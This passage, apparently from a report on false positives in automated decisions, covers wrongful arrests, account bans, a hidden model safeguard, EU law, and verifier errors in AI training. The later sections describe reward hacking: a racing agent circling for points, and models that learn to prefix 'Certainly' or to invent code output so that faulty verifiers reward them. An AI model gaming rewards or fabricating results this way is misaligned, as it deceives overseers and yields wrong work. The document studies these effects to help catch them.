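Police in the United States have made the same kinds of mistake, with far more serious results. In October 2025 an AI system monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it but, as at Discord, the action went ahead. The principal didn't realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support, and officers handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen at gunpoint.

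In Detroit, the review was at fault. Police were investigating a theft of watches, and face recognition software matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Police put the photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft picked it out. They arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, although he had nothing to do with the crime.

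The line-up added little to the evidence from the face recognition search. The software had chosen Williams because his photo resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing the photos with the same video was likely to choose him too. An alibi or a phone record would have been evidence that didn't depend on his face. Under a settlement with Williams in June 2024, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one.

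Independent evidence matters more when the database is larger. If a search covers ten million photos and wrongly matches one stranger in a million, it will produce about ten innocent matches. If it also finds the culprit, each of the eleven people has about a 9% chance of being guilty, before the police consider any other evidence. That justifies asking them where they were, but not arresting them. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, all the matches are innocent.

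Number-plate readers can go wrong at either of the two places where errors enter a system. In San Francisco in 2009, a camera misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and reported her car as stolen, and officers held her at gunpoint. In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, officers stopped a family's car because its plate number matched a stolen vehicle's, and they made the children lie face down on the ground. The number was right, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana and the family had an SUV with Colorado plates. In both cases an officer could have cleared the driver by comparing the car with the police record before drawing a weapon.

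### Meta's account bans

Much less is known about Meta's bans on Facebook and Instagram, because the public evidence is mainly users' allegations and what Meta chooses to confirm.

Boston 25, a television station, interviewed three people in Massachusetts who had lost accounts. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother, said Meta had accused her of child sexual exploitation without telling her which post was responsible. She suspects a family photo with her great-grandchild. Rachel Froio, who runs a restaurant, suspects a video in which she said "love these kids" in praise of her young staff. Meta restored her account within a few days. Neither woman's guess about the cause has been confirmed. The third, Cheryl Gilson, had been locked out for more than a year after what she believes was an attempted hack.

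The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts in a report that Infobae published in Spanish as *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026). Meta said that two of the bans were mistakes, one was legitimate, and two followed hacks. One of the mistaken bans was on the account of Camille Hanson, an English teacher with almost a million followers, whom Meta had accused of fraud. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she couldn't ask for another review, but it later apologised and restored the account. Her case shows that an appeal can fail even when the ban is wrong, though the five accounts can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate because the reporters chose them.

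Meta said it had been right to block the hacked accounts because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. One belonged to Athenia Rodney, whose group commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Blocking her account was correct if the target was accounts that had posted prohibited material, but a false positive if the target was owners who had broken the rules. A temporary hold would have stopped the hacker while Rodney proved who she was. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned Rodney, who was living in Atlanta, about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, so it already had evidence that somebody else might be responsible. She sent identity documents and complained to several agencies, but Meta restored the account only after the newspaper asked about it.

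Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists precision at the end of the first half of 2026 as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta publishes no separate figure for account bans, which could be more or less accurate than its other decisions.

A ban is much less likely to rest entirely on errors if it requires several strikes. Suppose 9% of strikes are wrong and an account is banned after five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.09⁵, or about six in a million. In practice it would be higher, since someone who posts chessboards will post more of them. If a single violation is enough for a ban, 9% of bans would be wrong.

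### The Oversight Board's findings

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that Meta uses both routes. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and this was the Board's first case about a permanent ban. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face. The account was close to the strike limit, but Meta banned it because of the severity of the threats.

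The Board decided on 4 June 2026 that the ban was correct, so the case is not evidence that Meta bans innocent people. But the Board also used it to examine how Meta bans accounts in general. It found too few penalties between the mildest and the most severe. Facebook can suspend an account for a limited time, but on Instagram the main penalty short of a ban was to stop users from broadcasting live. Meta had imposed such restrictions on this account ten times. The Board doubted that they had much effect, since many people never broadcast and accounts with up to 1,000 followers can't. It suggested making an account read-only for a set period, which would stop the harmful posts but let the owner post again afterwards.

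The Board also found that Meta's rules were hard to follow and sometimes contradictory. One page set the threshold for a possible 30-day posting ban at five strikes, while another set it at ten. A user who read both could not have known how close they were to the ban.

The Board received more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board described these experiences as anecdotal and did not investigate them individually, but it set out what a fair appeal requires. Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision is wrong, and a company shouldn't put the same information through the same automated process and expect a different answer. The Board also asked companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially when one violation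 can end an account. Because the case was a pilot, these are principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta.

Meta reviewed the threats against the journalist only after she had complained to employees she knew, much as Dunnagan got his account back after Google employees saw his post. A good appeal system would have to work for people without contacts at the company, whether they want someone else banned or are contesting their own ban.

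### Notice has to come before appeal

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Anthropic put users in this position in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard they could not see.

The safeguard covered requests about building advanced language models, such as how to set up the computing systems that train them. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Fable openly handed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, but it kept answering those about building language models, only less effectively. The original text, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or making a small adjustment to its weights.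 Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected strongly. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the secrecy "appalling", and Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that it would hold back the use of AI in research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It would send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and give developers who reached the model through their own software a reason for any refusal.

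Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to reduce false positives. It explained in a statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which would let it release Fable quickly "with very few false positives". This argument is reasonable, because Fable's other safeguards have wide safety margins partly to withstand such probing.

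A safeguard with more false positives can still do less harm if each one wastes less of the user's time. In an invented example, a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 100 answers, and each affected user spends two hours looking for a fault in their own code, which wastes 200 hours in total. A visible safeguard makes ten times as many mistakes, but each user needs only two minutes to read the notice and turn to another tool, so the total is about 33 hours. The visible safeguard could do more harm if no other tool were good enough.

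Secrecy also makes false positives harder to count. A user who gets a poor answer will probably assume that the model isn't good at the task, so the developer receives no complaint to investigate. Anthropic could have audited a random sample of the weakened answers, but it published no audit results with its claim of "very few" mistakes. The 0.03% figure is the share of traffic affected, including the requests Anthropic meant to affect.

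A notice needs enough detail for the recipient to answer it. Dunnagan's notice said a bot might have created his account, so he could reply that he had made it himself. Rodney's notice referred only to her account "or the activity on it" and attributed the action to Meta's technology. She searched her group's photo archive for a post that might have caused the ban but found none, which would make sense if a hacker had posted the offending material. Meta could have identified the rule, the date and the post without revealing how its detector works. For child abuse material, it might have to describe the post instead of showing it.

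### What European law requires

Two European laws make some of these principles legal duties. The Digital Services Act covers how online platforms moderate content and accounts, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people more generally.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a service that stores users' content to give reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. The reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the rule it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to contest it, and the user must receive them no later than the restriction takes effect. A social network that secretly demoted a user's posts, as Anthropic secretly weakened Fable's answers, would normally break this rule.

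Article 20 requires platforms to let users appeal a decision electronically and free of charge for at least six months after they learn of it. Platforms must handle complaints promptly and carefully, reverse decisions when the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, which platforms may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means".

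This still leaves platforms a lot of room:

- Article 20 applies to the complaint, so a machine may impose the original ban alone.
- It doesn't specify how much time a person must spend on each complaint, or what evidence they must see.
- It covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, which includes Instagram but generally not a private conversation with a chatbot. Most small companies are exempt.
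- A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, but that body's decision isn't binding.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

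Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the words "solely" and "significant". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as a decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose scores lenders used to turn down applicants. Splitting the scoring and the final decision between two organisations therefore doesn't always avoid Article 22. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Losing an account that someone uses to earn a living is much more likely to count as significant than losing one they hardly use.

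The contract exception may become wider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

Neither article sets a minimum for how often reviewers must catch a mistake. A company could give qualified staff full authority to overturn bans but show them only the records that the detector used. It would plausibly comply with both laws even if those staff upheld most of the wrong flags. A regulator could test for this by giving the reviewers a sample of flags already known to be wrong and counting how many they uphold.

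## Checking again when people or models adapt to the score

Error rates that a team measured correctly before launch can be wrong a few months later, because acting on a score changes which cases get scored. Developers who can check answers automatically give their models harder problems. Spammers who keep losing accounts change their behaviour. A model trained to earn a high score produces outputs unlike the ones used to test that score.

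### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a language model gets 20% of problems right, the verifier accepts 180 correct and 40 wrong answers out of every 1,000, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems, where the model is right only 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 9 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 15% because correct answers are rarer.

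Developers often deal with hard problems by letting the model try until the verifier accepts something. A formula in Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows why this doesn't improve precision. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. With up to *N* attempts, the chance of returning a correct answer is

(*a* ÷ *s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ].

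The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The ratio *a* ÷ *s* is the precision, and *N* has no effect on it. On the hard problems, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
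| 100 | 15.3% | 84.4% | 0.2% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 8 correct answers per 100 problems and 46 wrong ones.

When problems vary in difficulty, precision falls with more attempts. In an even mix of the easier and harder problems, 68% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, and a fifth of the accepted answers come from the harder problems. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually produces an accepted answer, so the harder problems' share rises to half and precision falls to 49%.

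Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit and tested it on two collections of short programming tasks. They used each collection's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and left the hard ones. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

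They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. If the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. The exact numbers may not carry over to other work, since people had written the tests and the verifier never rejected correct code.

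### The verifier's own error rates can change

A better generator makes correct answers more common, but the verifier can also miss a larger share of the wrong ones, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Iyengar found that the original tests for one of the same collections accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding that accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. That finding concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while the rate here is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept all correct programs, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But a team that assumed the strong model's wrong programs would pass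 at the weak model's rate of 1.5% would expect one or two wrong acceptances in 1,000 attempts and get 31.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a larger change. The false positive rate of a verifier that had no reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the generator grew stronger.

A verifier that gives a score is easier to correct than a fixed set of tests because its threshold can be adjusted. Iyengar compared two generators using 19 reward models, which are trained to predict how good an output is. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often than the weaker one's. When he reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

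Asking more judges may not help either. A majority vote lowers the precision a verifier can reach if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models acting as judges. On a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The share of problems solved barely changed, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine votes raised the share solved by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

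The right threshold also depends on how many attempts the system allows. When an AI agent had one attempt at each of several hundred real software problems, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct solutions and the agent couldn't try again. A strict threshold became worthwhile with four or more attempts. Yet *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of this kind of sampling assume an accurate verifier.

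### Selecting the highest score

Many systems generate several outputs and return the one with the highest score. Their accuracy depends on how reliable the highest scores are, which an average over all accepted outputs may not show.

A score can be modeled as the output's true value plus an error, so selecting for high scores selects for both high true values and large errors. If the two terms are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and equal variance, each accounts for half of a high score on average. An output that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2. High scores overstate the true value, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average.

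This can fail when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In the last column below, the true values are still normal with a variance of 1, but the errors come from a heavy-tailed Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
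| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an output that scores 20 probably has an ordinary true value and a very large error, because a true value near 20 is far less likely. Selecting for higher scores raises the expected true value up to a point, then brings it back towards the average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves when each of these results holds as the threshold rises without limit. Both proofs assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite mean.

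- The average true value above the threshold falls back to the average of all outputs if a very large sum of two errors is almost always due to just one of them, and if large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. As *t* grows, the chance of a true value above *t*, divided by the chance of an error above *t*, has to shrink faster than 1 ÷ *t*ᵖ for some *p* greater than 1.
- The average true value grows without limit if the true value has no upper bound and the error's tail is very light. The chance of an error above *t* + 1 has to become negligible compared with the chance of one above *t*, as it does for normal errors.

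Developers who train a model on a score usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach any average score with almost no penalty by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated output, while its outputs are no better on average than before. Kwa and colleagues did not claim that training would necessarily find this solution.

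Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models, which mostly looked light-tailed. That makes the worst case less likely for those two models, but it doesn't show that the errors are harmless. The favourable proof also assumes independence, which they think real reward models violate. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, and longer answers are often worse, selecting for its score can lower quality even without a heavy tail.

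Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The "target" here is the proxy, since that is what people aim for. *The governance misspecification problem* retells a well-known case from 2016, in which OpenAI rewarded an AI agent in a boat-racing game for points instead of its place in the race. The agent earned more points by driving in circles than by finishing.

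In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised outputs harder for a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The experiments used models of that time and treated the large model's score as the truth, so a developer today can't use them to predict where the decline will begin.

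### Training a model on imperfect verdicts

Verifiers also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A verifier with low precision can still be useful for this. In the opening example, the verifier is 18 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so correct answers receive more reward on average even when most accepted answers are wrong.

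Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. Let *J* be the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, or 0.85 in the example. If *x* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards and *η* the learning rate, then *x* changes over time at the rate

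−*η* × (*J* ÷ *σ*) × *x*²(1 − *x*)².

Everything except *J* is positive, so wrong answers die out when *J* is above zero and take over when it is below zero. As long as *J* is above zero, the verifier's errors only slow the decline in wrong answers. This result assumes that the errors are random given whether an answer is correct, and that the model sometimes gets the problem right. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they used artificially corrupted rewards to train a small model to write code.

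It is less clear whether false acceptances or false rejections do more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code experiments at a *J* of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, with mixed results. When the verifier rejected half the correct answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the peak reward was 0.896, against 0.878 with the rates swapped. With 15% in place of 5%, the first arrangement did worse, at 0.860 against 0.886. Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, and the paper draws no general conclusion about which error is worse.

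The difference is much larger when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal sums, where they could check every answer, and added specific faults to the verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one format, the models stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual. When it accepted near misses, it was soon accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, so the reward provided little signal for further improvement.

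Another planted fault made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", one model began its answers with it, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% for normal training, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code that it could not run and to make up the result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Some runs collapsed even though the false positive rate before training was very low. One fault did more damage than a version with a higher error rate, so the rate alone does not reliably predict the effect of training.

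Faults that arise naturally may be milder. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests were weak by accident. The share of wrongly accepted code did not grow during training, and accuracy on separate tasks was almost unaffected. However, close to half of the reward given to code that stricter tests rejected went to code with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks that developers could have identified beforehand. The weak tests probably did less harm because each had a different weakness, so no single habit was rewarded on every task.

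False rejections are the more common problem in mathematics, where a rule may fail to match two equal answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an appeal step in which a small language model rechecks rejected answers. Correcting such errors has typically improved the trained model by only one to three percentage points.

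A developer should therefore look first for false acceptances that a model could learn to cause, and then for rejections of whole classes of correct answers. The evidence for this order comes mostly from small models and from mathematics and code tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Adding or removing a judge

A team that finds too many false acceptances may want to add another check, but the benefit depends partly on how often that check rejects correct work, as Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) show in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*. They studied autoformalization, in which a language model translates an informal argument into a form that a proof-checking program can read. The program can confirm that the argument is valid but not that the translation kept its meaning, so language models judge that. If a draft fails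 any of eight checks, the model revises it, up to five times.

Let *w* be the share of problems for which the system returns an accepted but wrong translation, and *g* the share for which it returns an accepted and correct one. Now add a judge that would accept a share *m* of those wrong translations and reject a share *e* of the correct ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new rate of accepted but wrong translations, *w*′, must satisfy

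*mw* ≤ *w*′ ≤ *w* + *eg*.

The lower limit covers wrong translations that the new judge also misses. The upper limit arises because rejecting a correct draft makes the system continue to a later one, which may be wrong and still pass. If *w* is 15%, *g* is 70%, *m* is 40% and *e* is 10%, the new rate is between 6% and 22%. An additional judge can therefore increase the number of wrong outputs, but only if it sometimes rejects correct ones. (Xu and colleagues call such a rejection a false positive, because in their terminology a "positive" is a rejection.)

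They then removed one check at a time on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and e-SNLI, a collection of everyday inferences. The table shows the share of problems for which the system returned a wrong translation that passed the remaining checks.

| Check removed | ProofNet | e-SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| Each statement matches its source | 15.2% | 28.0% |
| Every claim in the source appears | 9.7% | 11.0% |
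| Symbols refer to the right concepts | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| The reasoning chain is complete | 30.4% | 13.0% |
| Syntax | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| Types are consistent | 28.4% | 10.3% |

The judge that compared individual statements was valuable on both ProofNet and e-SNLI, while two of the other judges made almost no difference. The reasoning check was very useful on ProofNet, where it mostly relayed errors found by the proof-checking program. On e-SNLI, a language model made all of the check's decisions and rejected many correct translations. Removing the check there raised the share of translations that passed from 50% to 64%, while the rate of accepted but wrong translations rose by only about two percentage points.

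These runs don't test the bound exactly, because removing a check also changes the feedback, which changes the later drafts. The rates are probably too low, because another language model labeled which translations were wrong, and people who reviewed its labels found that it had missed 72% of the errors on ProofNet and 39% on e-SNLI.

False rejections can also damage correct work. Among the e-SNLI problems that people checked, 24% had a correct first draft that the system rejected. Revision corrected 16% of the problems but turned 8% from right to wrong.

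### When people adapt

People respond to a score because they care what the system does with it. In the million-account example, the detector flags 855 targets and 5,739 innocent accounts. If half of those 855 targets learn to avoid the proxy and innocent users don't change their behavior, the system flags about 428 targets and the same 5,739 innocent accounts. Precision falls from 13% to about 7%, while the false positive rate stays at 0.57%. The total number of flags drops by only 6%, which a team could easily mistake for normal weekly variation.

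If half of the wrongly flagged users adapted instead, precision would rise to about 23%. Explaining what triggers a suspension can therefore raise or lower precision, depending on who adapts more. People who run thousands of bots have a stronger reason to study the rules than someone who logs in from abroad once a year.

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models this adaptation as a game in which an institution announces a rule and people then change their recorded characteristics if a better decision is worth the effort or expense. The institution does best with the rule that is most accurate after people respond, which may differ from the most accurate rule on past data.

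A stricter rule can protect an institution while making things harder for honest people. Say a lender accepts applicants with a credit score of at least 600, and many applicants find it worthwhile to raise their score by up to 50 points in ways that don't make them more likely to repay. The lender can keep out the same people as before by moving the threshold to 650. But a reliable borrower with a score of 620, who used to qualify without doing anything, now has to spend time or money to gain another 30 points. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues call what qualified people must spend to be accepted the social burden. They show that this burden grows as institutions defend themselves this way, and that it can be heavier for groups who find it harder to change their scores.

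Not all adaptation is a problem. A borrower who raises a score by paying off debts may really have become more likely to repay. But a score can also rise when the borrower is no more likely to repay, so the lender has to check later repayments to tell the two cases apart.

A proxy can also fail when technology changes. *The governance misspecification problem* describes a 1992 American law that imposed royalties on digital audio recording devices. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape, so the law's definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later found that the law did not cover a portable MP3 player that copied music from a computer, and the law was obsolete within six years. The article recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text and review the rule often. This is also good advice for people who run automated systems.

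### What to check again, and when to stop

After launch, a team should keep auditing random samples of its current actions, using the same written target and the same kinds of independent evidence as before. Each sample must be large enough to detect a harmful change. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, about 390 reviews in each of two audits give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 13% to 7%. A service that reviews 100 suspensions a week could complete a new audit every month. It also needs evidence about targets the system misses, such as reports from victims, because people who avoid the proxy don't appear in a sample of suspensions.

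For a verifier, reviewers should sample the current model's outputs and group them by difficulty and number of attempts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. For a reward model, reviewers should look closely at the highest-scoring outputs, because the system will use those.

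Some changes call for a new audit straight away:

| Change | What may be different | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained generator | How often it is right, and how convincing its mistakes are | Both of the verifier's error rates |
| More attempts per problem | The share of accepted answers that come from hard problems | Precision by number of attempts |
| New threshold, detector or judge | Which cases the system accepts or flags | Precision and missed targets |
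| New country, product or group of users | The base rate and the mismatch rate, *q* | False positive rate in each group |
| The criterion becomes public, or the penalty grows | Who still satisfies the proxy | Precision, and targets found by other means |
| The score rises but independent results don't | How much of the score is error | True value of the highest-scoring outputs |

The team should decide before launch what result would make it stop acting automatically, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad audit later. With the costs used earlier, a ban is worthwhile only if precision is above 9.1%. At 7% precision, each ban does about $12 more harm than good. Asking for a code by text message still has a net benefit of about $26, so the team can stop banning accounts and keep asking for the code.

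An audit that finds 28 targets among 400 suspensions gives an estimate of 7%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 10%. The interval includes the 9.1% limit, so the team also has to decide beforehand how to handle an uncertain result. For a ban, the team can reasonably require the whole interval to be above the limit, and stop if it isn't. The original audit, with an interval of 10% to 17%, would have passed. A text-message check does so little harm that the team could continue it until the whole interval is below the limit for that check.

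The same rule applies to a verifier. If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, automatic acceptance is worthwhile only above a precision of 80%. The verifier in the opening example barely exceeds that threshold on the easier problems and falls far below it on the harder ones, so the team could keep automatic acceptance for the easier problems and send the harder ones to a person.

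Developers should pause training when the reward keeps rising but the trusted measure stalls or falls. Correcting the reward only occasionally may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth training step, it restored progress in models that would otherwise have stopped improving. But preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models kept the habit that had earned them false rewards. It is safer to return to a version of the model from before the problem began, repair the verifier and measure its errors on new outputs.
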